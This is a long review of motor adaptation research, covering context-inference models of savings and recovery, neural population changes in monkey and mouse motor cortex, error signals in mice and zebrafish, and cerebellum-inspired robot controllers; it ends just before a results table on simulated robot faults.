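In a hypothetical example, a person practised with a cursor rotated by 10° and then went back to a normal cursor. They have one memory for the normal context, with no rotation, and another for the rotated context, with a rotation of 8° because they had not quite finished learning. They now think there is a 90% chance that the next trial will be normal. Their estimate of the rotation on any one trial is noisy, with a standard deviation of 5°. The experimenter then turns the 10° rotation back on.

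1. Each memory makes a prediction. The normal context predicts 0° and the rotated context 8°.
2. The person compares the predictions with the feedback, which suggests a rotation of 10°. The relative likelihood of this under each context is exp(−gap² / (2 × 5²)). This is 0.135 for the normal context, where the gap is 10°, and 0.923 for the rotated one, where it is 2°.
3. Bayes' rule multiplies each likelihood by the earlier probability. The products are 0.9 × 0.135 = 0.122 and 0.1 × 0.923 = 0.092. Dividing by their sum gives the rotated context a probability of 43%, up from 10%.
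4. Both memories move towards the observed 10°, each in proportion to the probability of its context. With a learning rate of 0.2, the normal memory goes from 0° to 1.1° and the rotated one from 8° to 8.2°. COIN would derive the learning rate from how uncertain each memory is.
5. A context that the person has never met also competes in step 3. It makes only vague predictions, so here it ends up with less than 1%. Had the cursor gone 20° the other way, neither memory would have fitted. A new context with an initial probability of 1% and a spread of 30° would then have reached about 82%, and the person would have started a third memory.
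6. The next movement mixes the memories. If contexts persist from one trial to the next 90% of the time, the rotated context now has a probability of 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 0.57, or about 44%. The person corrects by 0.44 × 8.2° + 0.56 × 1.1°, which is about 4.3°.

The correction was 0.8° before the rotation returned, and it rose by 3.5° in one trial. Of that rise, 2.8° would have happened even if neither memory had changed. Tabas and colleagues call this kind of change apparent learning, because the person has changed their mind about which situation they are in. An ordinary learning curve can't separate it from proper learning, which creates or alters a memory.

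### Recovery after a brief reminder

Heald and colleagues tested the model by adding a reminder to the usual test of spontaneous recovery. They inserted two reaches in the original force field near the start of the final phase, in which a channel prevents errors. Much of the first adaptation returned immediately and then faded slowly.

The two-rate model also produces a rebound here, but with a different shape. With the values Smith and colleagues fitted, and 15 reversed trials as in their experiment, two reminders raise the output from 0.11 to 0.48. Most of the gain is in the fast state, so the output falls to 0.29 five trials later. In COIN, the reminders are strong evidence that the first context is back, and nothing in the channel clearly contradicts this. When the paper appeared, Columbia's Zuckerman Institute explained that a seemingly lost memory can return once the person believes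 its context is back.

A single reminder can bring back some of what a person learned before a washout. In *Motion state-dependent motor learning based on explicit visual feedback is quickly recalled*, people who had learned and unlearned a force field produced 3% of the ideal force before a single reach in the field and 32% after it. This rise is less striking given that a first-time learner in the two-rate model reaches 23% after one trial. A second group, which had learned from explicit visual feedback instead of being pushed, rose from almost zero to 54%.

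### How quickly people switch

In the worked example, the person was still unsure which context they were in after a single trial. If the rotation had been 20° and the memory 16°, they would have been more than 99% sure after the same trial that they were in the rotated context. People should therefore switch abruptly when perturbations are large and gradually when they are small.

Oh and Schweighofer had found this pattern before COIN existed. People who had learned a 20° rotation switched between it and a normal cursor with a lag of one trial, while people who had learned a 10° rotation took longer. Oh and Schweighofer thought the 10° group had treated the small rotation as a change to their normal movements, and so had only one memory. In *The effects of probabilistic context inference on motor adaptation*, Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel (2023) reproduced both results using a simplified version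 of COIN with two memories and the same settings. They point out that the 10° group still showed some savings, which a single overwritten memory would not produce.

The simplified model may also explain an odd result by Davidson and colleagues. One group learned a force field and then one three times as strong, while another learned the same field and then its opposite. When the original field came back, the change was equally large for both groups, but the group coming from the stronger field adjusted faster. Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel suggest that the first surprising reach makes people briefly suspect that there is no field, which pulls their force towards zero. People coming from the stronger field reach the correct force on the way to zero, whereas those coming from the opposite field are only halfway there at zero. The difference between the groups disappeared when they removed the "no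 field" context from the simulation.

These comparisons are only qualitative, and Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel gave their simulated participants the correct number of contexts and odds of a change, both of which real participants have to learn. Tabas and colleagues write that the neural basis of contextual inference is unknown, and that updating several memories at once seems to contradict the usual view that only one memory is active at a time.

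### Learning two opposite mappings at once

Separate memories would explain how people can learn two opposite force fields at once with the help of a cue. *The effect of contextual cues on the encoding of motor memories* found that colour cues had little or no effect, but showing the movement in a different part of the workspace worked well.

*Timescales of motor memory formation in dual-adaptation*, which found a separate spontaneous recovery for each cue, used such a shift. Ten people always made the same physical reach but saw it 10 cm to the left or right of its true position, and the side determined which way the robot pushed. They learned to produce about 80% of the ideal force against the push in each direction.

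A person's plan for their next movement is another effective cue. In *Motor Planning, Not Execution, Separates Motor Memories*, the direction of the field depended on a second target, to which people moved straight after the first. After 1,200 reaches in the fields, they produced about 40% of the ideal force. This learning depended on planning the second movement rather than making it. *The Value of the Follow-Through Derives from Motor Learning Depending on Future Actions* found that people can even learn a field whose direction depends on the combination of where a movement starts and where it will end, when neither alone is informative. This was hard, and people produced only about 50% of the ideal force after five days.

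People could succeed at such tasks without separate memories. *Plan-based generalization shapes local implicit adaptation to opposing visuomotor transformations* mentions that a single map could instead change in opposite ways in different places. Automatic learning spreads only a short distance from the practised movement, so two sufficiently different plans could each have their own correction without the person inferring the context. This would explain why plans and locations work better than colours.

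Yet colour did work as a cue in a rotation experiment by Sungshin Kim and colleagues, which Cuevas Rivera and Kiebel also simulated. A coloured light showed whether the cursor was normal or rotated by 40° in either direction. People switched immediately and accurately, even while their correction was still well short of 40°. They may have used the light to choose where to aim, which is easier with a large rotation than with a push that lasts half a second.

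### Three explanations of savings

Savings could come from slow learning that has not fully faded, from a remembered strategy, or from recognising a context and reusing the memory formed in it. These explanations predict different results for an experiment in which Hadjiosif and colleagues had 40 people learn a rotation for 80 trials, complete 800 washout trials, and then relearn the rotation.

People relearned faster, with savings of about 14%. Leftover slow learning can't explain this, because less than 0.2% of the slow state in the two-rate model would remain after that long.

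People could easily remember a strategy over 800 trials. But the learning that remained when they stopped aiming also showed savings. Implicit aiming could explain this, because people could remember a strategy without knowing that they had one.

Recognising a context fits all of this, but it does not fit the finding that recalibration weakens on relearning. *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects on explicit and implicit learning processes* reports this weakening alongside savings in deliberate strategies. If people simply retrieved everything they had stored for that context, both recalibration and deliberate strategies should have improved.

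| Finding | Leftover slow learning | Remembered strategy | Recognised context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Savings after a few reversed trials | Explains it | Could explain it | Explains it |
| Savings after 800 washout trials | Does not | Explains it | Explains it |
| Savings that remain when people stop aiming | Does not, after a long washout | Only if the strategy is unconscious | Explains it |
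| Weaker recalibration on relearning | Does not | Does not | Does not |

The second and third explanations in the table can overlap, because a person might store a strategy and retrieve it by recognising the context. In *Crosstalk Between Auditory and Visual information in Motor Learning and Savings*, a 2026 study, people could not learn a rotation from sound alone, but those who had first learned it by sight did adapt when they met it again with only sound. The study attributes this to a memory of the previously rewarded hand direction, which comes back when the reward stops. This is a memory of an action, but the missing reward also acts as a cue to the context.

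### Cues that work like Pavlov's bell

Cues might also influence movements through simple association, without inference about hidden situations. *Contextual effects in sensorimotor adaptation adhere to associative learning rules* (Avraham, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) used a method from eyeblink conditioning, in which an animal learns to blink at a tone that precedes a puff of air. The experimenters told 16 people to reach for a target as soon as they heard a tone or saw a light. They clamped the cursor so that it always missed by 15° after one signal and went straight to the target after the other.

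After 600 such trials, the experimenters removed the cursor. The signal previously paired with the miss still shifted the next reach about 1.1° further in the learned direction than the other signal did. Total adaptation had reached about 15°, so the signal accounted for only a small part of it.

The size of the effect depended on timing. When the tone or light came about a second before a separate signal to move, 64 people showed no reliable effect. The effect returned, at about 0.8°, in another 64 people who got both signals together. Eyeblink conditioning has a similar time limit. Avraham and colleagues suggest that colour cues failed in earlier experiments partly because they appeared too early. COIN can use cues, but its calculations don't require them to arrive within a few hundred milliseconds.

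The associative theory uses the Rescorla–Wagner rule, in which the strength V of each cue changes by

ΔV = α × β × (λ − total V)

where α is how noticeable the cue is, β is a learning rate, λ is the most that the error can support, and total V is the combined strength of all cues present. Two cues presented together therefore have to share the available strength. Avraham and colleagues trained 22 people with the tone and light together and then tested each alone. The people who responded more to the tone responded less to the light (a correlation of −0.72), as the rule predicts.

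This is good evidence that cues can acquire some control over automatic adaptation. It does not replace the idea of stored contexts, because the basic rule treats washout as unlearning, which leaves nothing behind to produce savings or spontaneous recovery. People in the experiments also only had to tell an error from no error, not learn two opposite corrections.

### Estimating the disturbance directly

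*Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework* (Sharma, 't Hart and colleagues, February 2026) models adaptation to rotated cursors without using probabilities. It applies the disturbance observer, a method engineers use to estimate an outside influence that they can't measure. In this model, the brain uses a copy of its own command to calculate where the cursor should have gone, and attributes the unexplained part of the error to the rotation. On every trial, the estimate of the rotation moves a fixed fraction of the way towards that value. With a fraction of 0.3, which suits fast rotation learning, the estimate for a 30° rotation is 9° after one trial, 15.3° after two and 19.7° after three.

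A second system learns from this estimate more slowly, and the amount it can learn levels off. It controls the hand when there is no cursor or when people have been told to ignore it. Behaviour can change abruptly when the cursor disappears because control passes from one system to the other. This reproduces Bond and Taylor's finding that people had similar aftereffects whether they had learned a small rotation or a large one.

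Sharma and colleagues criticise COIN for assuming that the brain receives a noisy measurement of the perturbation itself, without explaining where that measurement comes from. The objection is fair, and the worked example above made the same assumption. Sharma and colleagues' model shows how the brain could obtain such a measurement from the visible error and its own command, so the two models could be complementary.

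The new model is less convincing as a rival to COIN. It can produce recovery after a brief reminder, but Sharma and colleagues show this only in a simulated rotation experiment, while Heald and colleagues observed it in people reaching in force fields. Sharma and colleagues get savings after a full washout by either doubling the model's response to the latest error or adding a deliberate aim that cancels half the rotation, but the model doesn't determine when either should happen.

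Learning two opposite rotations would require a separate observer for each. The model also fits one experiment poorly after the rotation reverses, and Sharma and colleagues wonder whether people had switched to a second internal model. They don't yet have a rule for when this switch should happen.

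## What changes in the brain's activity during fast adaptation (2012 to 2026)

Someone who has adapted to a rotated cursor sends different commands to the same muscles. Many of these commands pass through the motor cortex, so the activity of its neurons must change within minutes. Either the synapses between these neurons have changed, or the same circuit is receiving different input from elsewhere. For about a decade, most of the evidence seemed to favour different input. A mouse experiment from March 2026 is the best evidence so far that connections within the motor cortex change too.

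### Activity as a point in space

Researchers describe the combined activity of many neurons as a point in space, using each neuron's firing rate as a coordinate. If three neurons fire at 30, 10 and 30 spikes per second, their activity is the point (30, 10, 30) in a space with three axes. The point moves as the rates change. With 90 neurons, the space has 90 axes and is impossible to picture, but the geometry works the same way.

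The point usually stays within a small part of this space. Suppose neurons 1 and 3 share an input and always fire at the same rate, while neuron 2 varies independently. Every pattern the circuit produces then lies on a flat sheet inside the three-dimensional space. Researchers call such a sheet an intrinsic manifold. The point (30, 10, 10) is off the sheet, so the circuit can't reach it unless neurons 1 and 3 start firing at different rates.

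Experimenters can test whether this matters for learning by using a brain-computer interface, which moves a cursor according to recorded neural activity. They write the rule that turns activity into movement, so they know which patterns would solve the task. For example, the cursor's speed to the right might at first be the firing rate of neuron 1 minus that of neuron 2, and the experimenters then change this rule.

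| Rates of neurons 1, 2 and 3 | Original rule: 1 minus 2 | Reversed rule: 2 minus 1 | Different neurons: 1 minus 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30, 10, 30 (on the sheet) | +20 | −20 | 0 |
| 10, 30, 10 (on the sheet) | −20 | +20 | 0 |
| 30, 10, 10 (off the sheet) | +20 | −20 | +20 |

A monkey can learn the reversed rule by using each familiar pattern for the opposite direction. Under the rule in the last column, no familiar pattern moves the cursor.

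### Cursor mappings that monkeys could and couldn't learn

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014), in *Neural constraints on learning*, ran a less extreme version of this test. Two rhesus monkeys moved a cursor to eight targets using signals from electrodes in the motor cortex, while their arms stayed almost still. Each day the researchers recorded 85 to 91 signals, one per electrode, and identified ten patterns of joint activity that captured most of the variation the signals shared.

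The interface converted the signals into the ten patterns, and then converted the patterns into the cursor's velocity. The researchers altered the second step to create mappings that the monkeys could operate with patterns inside the manifold, and altered the first step to create mappings that required new combinations of activity outside it. One monkey had 600 trials with each new mapping and the other had 400. Both then returned to the original mapping for 200 trials.

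The monkeys regained good control of the cursor in the 42 sessions with mappings inside the manifold, but generally stayed impaired in the 54 sessions with mappings outside it. When the original mapping returned after a mapping inside the manifold, they briefly performed badly, which is called an aftereffect. Mappings outside the manifold left no aftereffect, as you would expect if the monkeys had learned little.

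Sadtler and colleagues chose the mappings so that both groups disrupted control equally at first and required similar changes in the tuning of individual neurons. A difference in initial difficulty therefore can't explain the result. The choice of ten dimensions probably doesn't matter much either, because ten described the activity almost as well as each day's estimated best number, which ranged from four to 16.

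These monkeys did not get better at learning new mappings over the course of the study, unlike Harlow's monkeys, which got better at solving new problems. But monkeys can learn mappings outside the manifold through gradual training, which took just over nine days on average in a later study cited by Feulner, Perich and colleagues (2022) in *Small, correlated changes in synaptic connectivity may facilitate rapid motor learning*. People can also keep improving at an interface for a long time. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* describes a paralysed man who typed by attempting finger movements. His speed rose from 30–40 characters a minute to 110 over successive sessions.

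Even inside the manifold, the monkeys' fast learning was limited. They mostly reused their existing patterns for different movements, which researchers call reassociation, although new patterns within the same ten dimensions would have moved the cursor faster. Reassociation would explain why an animal can improve quickly under a new mapping but still not become as good as it was under the old one.

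Learning speed also seems to depend on the type of neuron that controls an interface. In work that Mathis reviews, mice learned to control neurons that project towards the brainstem and spinal cord faster than those that project to other parts of the cortex.

### Changing the plan

Before an arm moves, activity in the premotor cortex, just in front of the motor cortex, already depends on the coming movement. If adaptation works by changing this planning activity, the activity must be able to change without moving the arm too early.

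Suppose premotor neuron A excites a cell in the motor cortex and premotor neuron B inhibits it equally strongly. If both fire 10 more spikes per second, their effects cancel and the cell's firing doesn't change. Such a change in premotor activity is called output-null. If only A fires faster, the cell responds, and the change is called output-potent. An output-null change can still affect the movement later, because premotor activity at the start of a movement influences how that activity then develops.

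Perich, Gallego and Miller (2018), in *A Neural Population Mechanism for Rapid Learning*, analysed the activity of hundreds of neurons in the premotor and motor cortex while monkeys adapted to perturbed reaches. Planning activity in the output-null dimensions changed during adaptation, but the relationship between output-potent activity and the motor cortex stayed the same. Perich and colleagues proposed that the premotor cortex can produce new movements in this way without any change in functional connectivity. However, functional connectivity is a statistical relationship between neurons' activity and only an indirect guide to their synapses.

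The change in planning extends to neurons that do not control the movement. In *Frontal and parietal planning signals encode adapted motor commands*, Ferrea, Morel and Gail (2025) had two monkeys move a cursor in three dimensions through a brain-computer interface, then rotated the cursor's path by 30° for 300 trials. They recorded from the motor and premotor cortex and from a parietal area farther back that helps plan reaches using visual information. In some sessions, the parietal neurons had no influence on the cursor.

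Planning activity in both the frontal and parietal areas followed the adapted command rather than the rotated cursor, even in neurons that weren't driving the interface. The parietal area's activity might have followed the cursor, because that area handles so much visual information. The link between changes in planning and the later corrections was stronger in the frontal areas than in the parietal area.

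This would happen if the monkeys were re-aiming, since the whole planning network would then prepare for a different movement. It could also happen if an automatic process corrected the command before it reached these areas. The monkeys showed aftereffects, but experimenters can't tell a monkey to stop re-aiming, so its aftereffects are weaker evidence of automatic learning than a person's. The monkeys' hands stayed at rest throughout, so they didn't need a conflict between the seen and felt movement of a limb to adapt.

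### A shift that outlasts the adaptation

Adapting to a force field seems to leave a lasting change in the motor cortex. In *Cortical preparatory activity indexes learned motor memories*, Sun, O’Shea and colleagues (2022) trained two monkeys to reach for 12 targets, then applied a force field only on reaches to one target. They recorded activity in the premotor and motor cortex during the pause before each reach.

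Some dimensions of this preparatory activity predicted the force that the monkey was about to produce. In these dimensions, the point for the trained target gradually moved towards the point for the neighbouring target on the side towards which the monkey had to push, opposite to the robot's push. The points for other nearby targets moved less, and the learned force also weakened with distance from the trained target. These changes resemble reassociation.

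In another dimension, which did not predict force, the points for all 12 targets moved together, even those for targets that the monkeys still reached for in the same way. Sun and colleagues call this a uniform shift. The shift produced activity patterns that had not appeared before learning. Random pushes of similar strength, which the monkeys could not learn to predict, did not produce such patterns.

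When the experimenters removed the force field, the monkeys' reaches and the activity that predicted force returned to normal over hundreds of trials, but the uniform shift in preparatory activity remained. The monkeys then relearned the same field faster than they had first learned it, an effect called savings. The shift is a good candidate for the memory behind savings because it lasts without affecting normal reaches.

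The directions of the shifts also fit what is known about interference:

| Force fields | Angle between the uniform shifts | Learning both fields together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite fields at the same target | Nearly 180° | The monkeys failed |
| Opposite fields at targets 30° apart | 127° and 128° in the two monkeys | More than 400 trials, compared with fewer than 200 for one field alone |
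| Fields at targets 90° apart | About 90° | Not tested |

If each reach shifts the activity in the opposite direction to the previous reach, the shifts cancel and the two memories can't separate. Shifts at right angles would not cancel.

The uniform shift looks like a physical counterpart of the separate memories in context inference, but the evidence is correlational because the researchers did not test whether moving the activity along the shift would make the monkeys learn faster. Simulated networks that learn one cursor mapping after another also develop lasting shifts without any special mechanism for keeping memories apart, and the size of their shifts does not predict how much learning they retain. Sun and colleagues also found no uniform shift when monkeys adapted to a rotated cursor. People show savings for rotations, so the shift probably can't explain savings in general.

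Losey, Hennig and colleagues (2024) found a different kind of trace with a brain-computer interface. After monkeys had learned a new mapping and returned to a familiar one, their brain activity remained better suited to the new mapping than it had been before they learned it, without making them worse at the familiar one. The researchers compare this to a skier who learns to snowboard, and whose brain activity during later skiing remains suitable for snowboarding. This is possible because many patterns of activity move a cursor in the same way, so an animal can change its activity without changing its performance.

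### Why recordings can't settle the matter

The argument for altered input relies heavily on correlations in firing between neurons. When monkeys adapt to a rotated cursor, neurons in the premotor and motor cortex that tend to fire together before learning still do so afterwards. Large changes to their synapses would probably have disrupted these correlations.

A small change in a neuron's firing might not reveal its cause. If the neuron's firing rises from 20 to 21 spikes per second, it may be receiving 5% more input, or the same input through synapses that are 5% stronger. We can't tell which from a recording of its firing rate. The dispute over Purkinje cells and the vestibulo-ocular reflex lasted for decades because of a similar ambiguity.

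Feulner and colleagues investigated this with a simulated network, where they could choose which connections could change. One part of the network represented the premotor cortex and sent its output to a second part, the motor cortex, which controlled a simulated hand. After the network had learned to reach for eight targets, they trained it to compensate for a 30° rotation. In one version, only the connections upstream of the two areas could change, and in another, only the connections within them could.

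Both versions learned the task and largely preserved the correlations between neurons, consistent with the small changes in correlation that Feulner and colleagues found in 11 recording sessions from two monkeys. The average connection changed by only 1–2% in either version, compared with 4–31% when the network first learned to reach.

Changes this small can be enough if they are coordinated. Suppose a neuron has 10,000 equally strong inputs. Strengthening every input by 1% raises the total by 1%, but randomly strengthening or weakening each one by 1% typically changes the total by only about 0.01%, because the changes mostly cancel. Even random changes of 10% would typically alter it by just 0.1%. In the simulated network, random changes ten times as large as the learned ones had no visible effect on the reaches.

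The recordings did slightly favour altered input. In the monkeys, activity changed more in the premotor cortex than in the motor cortex, and only the version with upstream changes reproduced this. This evidence is weak because it depends on how well the simulated areas match the real ones. Feulner and colleagues suggest testing rotations of 60° or 90°, where the two versions' predictions differ more clearly. Larger rotations should change the correlations in both areas if learning is upstream, but only in the motor cortex if it is local.

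Deng, Liufu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding implicit and explicit sensorimotor learning through neural dynamics*, propose that both explanations are right, but for different kinds of learning. They suggest that re-aiming changes only the starting point from which activity develops, while implicit learning changes synapses and so reshapes the manifold. This would fit the speed of re-aiming and the persistence of aftereffects. But the synapses that change could be in the cerebellum, which would then send different input to the motor cortex without changing the motor cortex's own manifold. Also, the aftereffects that Sadtler and colleagues found came from mappings that the monkeys could operate within their existing manifold.

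### Testing the connections themselves

Researchers can test more directly whether connections have changed by stimulating some neurons before and after learning and measuring how others respond. In *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning*, Daie, Aitken and colleagues (2026) did this in mice that learned to control a single neuron.

The researchers watched several hundred neurons in the motor cortex through a microscope, using a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. In each session they chose a new neuron, and whenever its activity rose above a threshold, a motor moved a water spout towards the mouse. The mouse could follow the spout's approach with its whiskers, and had ten seconds to bring it within reach.

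The mice improved within minutes. By the 40th trial, the average response of the chosen neuron had slightly more than doubled. Most other neurons changed little, so the mice weren't simply making the whole area more active.

At the end of each session, the researchers used a laser to activate 100 groups of ten neurons, about 20 times each, and recorded how the surrounding neurons responded. They compared the responses from consecutive days. If activity in two places had become more strongly correlated during the task, stimulating one tended to have a stronger effect on the other. In the team's simulated networks, this relationship appeared when connections within the motor cortex changed, but not when only the connections bringing input to it changed.

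The changes mainly involved neurons that were active before a trial began. Daie and colleagues had expected stronger connections between neurons that were active just before the reward, while the spout was moving, but didn't find them. They suggest that the preparatory neurons recruit others and together send more excitation to the rest of the circuit, including the chosen neuron. A simplified network with these changes learned to move the spout. In monkeys adapting to a force field, the lasting shift in neural activity also appears during preparation, so small changes in preparatory activity may have large effects.

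This is much better evidence of local rewiring than recordings of activity alone, but the relationship was very weak. The correlation was 0.06 across some 82,000 comparisons, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation, though much of the rest may be measurement noise. The maps were also made a day apart, but the mice learned in minutes, so the connections may have changed too late to cause the early improvement. Daie and colleagues accept that upstream areas may also have contributed.

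The tasks also differed. The mice had to raise the activity of one neuron to get a reward, whereas monkeys with a rotated cursor could see the direction of each error. Local synaptic changes could be important for the mice's task, and altered input for the monkeys' task.

### Error signals in mice and fish

Adaptation requires a signal that current behaviour no longer works. Climbing fibres can provide this signal in the cerebellum, and neurons elsewhere also respond when a movement has an unexpected result.

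In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues had mice run on a ball in front of a virtual corridor that moved as they ran. Occasionally the corridor froze briefly while the mouse kept running. Some neurons in the primary visual cortex responded strongly to this mismatch. They responded less when the mouse watched a recording of the corridor that froze, so the sudden stop alone could not explain their activity.

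Later work from Keller's laboratory suggests that these neurons receive excitation related to running and inhibition related to the moving scene. The two roughly cancel when the scene moves as expected. If the scene freezes, the inhibition drops and the neuron fires. This comparison depends on experience, because mice that grew up with visual motion unrelated to their own running had much weaker mismatch responses. Their upbringing was similar to that of the kittens Held and Hein reared in baskets.

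Mismatch responses are sensory prediction errors, but nobody has shown that those in the visual cortex drive adaptation. The evidence is stronger for the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and limb position. Mathis describes mice that moved a joystick for 75 normal trials, 100 trials with a force that pushed it off course, and 75 more without the force. The mice adapted to the force and showed an aftereffect when it was removed. In 2017 Mathis and colleagues reported that silencing the somatosensory cortex with light while the force was on prevented mice from adapting, though they could still move the joystick normally. Silencing it after the mice had partly adapted stopped further learning but left the existing correction in place, so the area seems necessary for updating the learned correction but not for using it.

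Larval zebrafish, which have no neocortex, adapt within seconds to a change in how far each tail beat seems to carry them. A larva swims along with a moving pattern, as it would to hold its position in a stream. Experimenters can paralyse the fish, record the swimming signals in its motor nerves, and move the pattern in response, as if the fish were swimming. If they double the visual effect of each attempted tail beat, the fish soon makes weaker attempts to swim, and if they halve it, stronger ones.

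The larvae are transparent, so Misha Ahrens and colleagues could record from neurons throughout the brain during this task. In 2012 they reported adjustment-related activity in several regions, including the cerebellum and the inferior olive, where climbing fibres originate. Damage to the inferior olive impaired adaptation. In 2021 Markov and colleagues distinguished two ways the fish adjust. When the visual feedback changed unpredictably from one bout of swimming to the next, the fish reacted to what they saw during the bout. When a change lasted, they also recalibrated their swimming, and this depended on the cerebellum.

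The fish also have a much shorter-lived memory of how effective their swimming has been, which the brain may store in ongoing activity without any change in synapses. In 2016 Takashi Kawashima, Ahrens and colleagues found that serotonin cells in the brainstem respond to visual motion caused by the fish's own swimming, but hardly at all to other motion. When swimming has been very effective for a while, these cells stay active and keep the fish swimming gently for tens of seconds.

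## Robot controllers modelled on the cerebellum (1975 to 2026)

Engineers have built robot controllers based on Marr and Albus's theory of the cerebellum since the 1970s. Such a controller spreads its input over many simple units, adds up their weighted activity to produce a command, and uses each error to change the weights of the units that were active. These controllers do learn, but so do adaptive controllers that are not modelled on the brain. A robot's recovery from a fault is therefore weak evidence for the theory, unless someone also shows that the robot does worse without the part modelled on the cerebellum.

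### Albus's overlapping table

A robot arm's controller has to send a command to each joint, and the right command depends on the position, speed and load of all the other joints. Albus (1975), in *A New Approach to Manipulator Control*, argued that the equations for calculating these commands become unmanageable as engineers add realistic detail. He proposed that the controller look up its commands in a table and learn the entries through training.

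In Albus's Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller, or CMAC, each combination of input values selects a small set of memory locations, and the command is the sum of the numbers stored there. Similar combinations share locations, so the controller can work with a few thousand of them. A simple table with a separate entry for each combination would need 30¹⁰ entries, or about 590 trillion, for ten inputs with 30 possible values each. During training, a teacher supplies the correct command and the controller spreads the correction over the selected locations.

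The table below uses the pattern of overlaps from one of Albus's small examples. Suppose every location starts at zero and the correct output for input 1 is 8. One lesson with input 1 then adds 2 to each of its four locations.

| Input | Locations it selects | Output after one lesson with input 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | a, b, c, d | 8 |
| 2 | e, b, c, d | 6 |
| 3 | e, f, c, d | 4 |
| 4 | e, f, g, d | 2 |
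| 5 | e, f, g, h | 0 |

Input 2 gets most of the benefit without any training of its own, and input 5 gets none. This suits an arm, which usually needs similar commands in similar situations. If inputs 1 and 2 need very different commands, training on one partly undoes training on the other, and the controller has to alternate between them many times. Albus (1975) reported in *Data Storage in the Cerebellar Model Articulation Controller* that this repeated training converges if the required commands vary smoothly enough.

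With many inputs, there are still more named locations than the memory can hold, so a pseudorandom rule assigns them to the available memory. If each input selects 20 locations out of 2,000, two unrelated inputs share no locations 82% of the time and exactly one 16.5% of the time. Albus relied on further training to correct for these accidental overlaps.

CMAC copies the way the cerebellum expands its input into a very large number of cells. Albus believed that less than 1% of these cells are active at once. He wanted to reproduce what the cerebellum does without modelling its wiring. His 1975 paper sets out the design but doesn't compare it with other controllers. *A New Approach to Manipulator Control*, Albus's later retrospective for the US standards institute (NIST), describes the early impact as modest because interest in neural networks had collapsed by then. Interest picked up after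 1990. W. Thomas Miller had shown that CMAC could control robots in real time, and he and others found that it typically learned at least ten times faster than backpropagation, the usual way to train a neural network. This is a good reason to choose CMAC over other networks, but it doesn't show how CMAC compares with ordinary adaptive control.

### Feedback as the teacher

Training CMAC requires knowing the correct command. A robot can detect that its arm missed, but it cannot measure which motor commands would have prevented the miss. In 1987 Kawato, Furukawa and Suzuki proposed a solution, known as feedback-error learning, in *A hierarchical neural-network model for control and learning of voluntary movement*.

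Their robot has two controllers, whose outputs add up. An ordinary feedback controller turns the current error into a corrective command. It always acts late, because it needs an error before it can do anything. The other controller receives the desired movement and learns to issue the right command in advance. Its teaching signal is the feedback controller's output:

change in weight = η × input × feedback command

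where η is a small constant. Suppose a joint needs 10 units of torque to hold up a load, and the feedback controller supplies one unit for every degree that the joint sags. At first the predictive controller supplies nothing, and the joint sags by 10°. If the predictive controller takes over 30% of the feedback command after each attempt, the sag falls to 7°, then 4.9°, and after ten attempts to about 0.3°. The feedback command fades as the robot stops needing it, and learning stops with it.

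In simulations of a robot arm, the predictive controller gradually took over from feedback, and what it learned carried over to different and faster movements. Kawato's group then used the method on a PUMA industrial arm and on one with rubber actuators. *Learning Trajectory and Force Control of an Artificial Muscle Arm* (Katayama and Kawato, 1990) extended the method to control an arm's path and force at the same time.

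Feedback-error learning borrows an idea from a theory of the cerebellum, that climbing fibres carry an error already expressed as a motor command. Removing the feedback command isn't a useful test of this idea, because the predictive controller would have nothing to learn from. It also makes little sense to ask whether ordinary adaptive control would do as well, because feedback-error learning can itself be described as a form of nonlinear adaptive control.

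### A learner beside a frozen policy

A robot with a frozen policy can't learn to compensate for a motor that weakens later. In *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) left such a policy unchanged and ran a residual controller beside it, a small learner that only adds corrections to the policy's commands.

They tested it mainly on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, a flat two-legged runner with six motorised joints, the four-legged Ant, and Humanoid. Before introducing any fault, they recorded the joint positions and speeds of the healthy robot as it ran. This recording is the reference that tells the learner what the joints should be doing. At each moment the controller works as follows:

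1. It estimates how far the robot is through its stride and looks up the matching point in the recording.
2. It takes the position and speed of each joint, plus the acceleration that the recording calls for. On HalfCheetah this makes 18 numbers. A fixed random matrix turns them into 2,500 features, and any negative values become zero. The matrix never changes. This step imitates the granule cells.
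3. It keeps a running average of each feature over about 0.03 seconds and another over 0.3 seconds, and subtracts the slow average from the fast one. A feature that stays constant therefore soon drops out.
4. It multiplies the filtered features by learned weights to get a correction for each joint. There are four sets of weights for different parts of the stride, named microzones after the groups of Purkinje cells, and the controller blends smoothly from one to the next.
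5. Each set contains fast and slow weights, whose contributions add up. The fast ones learn 25 times as quickly but lose about a thousandth of their value at every step, so an unused correction halves in about 700 steps. The slow ones don't decay.

The arrangement in step 5 resembles the two-rate model that Smith and colleagues fitted to people's movements in a force field, although in that model what the slow process learns also decays a little.

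The learning rule is local, so each weight needs only the error at its own joint and the activity of its own feature:

r = ė + Λe

ΔW = η × r × Φᵀ / (‖Φ‖ + ε)

Here e is the gap between the recorded and actual joint positions, ė is the same gap for speed, Λ sets how much the position error counts, Φ is the list of filtered features and ε prevents division by zero. If a joint is 0.1 radians behind and 0.2 radians per second too slow, and Λ is 2, then r = 0.2 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.4. Errors below 0.25 cause no learning, which stops the weights from drifting when the robot is running well. Textbook adaptive control uses the same combination of position and speed errors.

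#### Limits on the correction

A learner that acts on a running robot can easily make it fall, so much of the design limits what the learner can do. On HalfCheetah, the controller clips each joint's learned correction at 0.15, where a full command is 1. It also suppresses the whole correction if the correction broadly opposes the policy's command.

A third limit on the correction depends on reward. The controller tracks a running average of the reward and compares it with the best so far. The strength of the correction grows while the average is clearly lower, and otherwise shrinks towards zero. With no fault, adding the residual controller changed HalfCheetah's total reward by less than 0.5%. The reward is always available in a simulator, but a real robot would need a way to measure it during use.

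When the experimenters removed a fault, the corrections soon faded and performance returned to normal. The slow weights don't decay, though, so such a controller might adapt faster if the same fault came back. This effect, called savings, would be worth testing for because it is one of the best-documented features of human adaptation.

### Results under simulated faults

The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs for one moderate fault of each kind. Two of the policies were trained with faults, and one of these also received an estimate of which fault was present.

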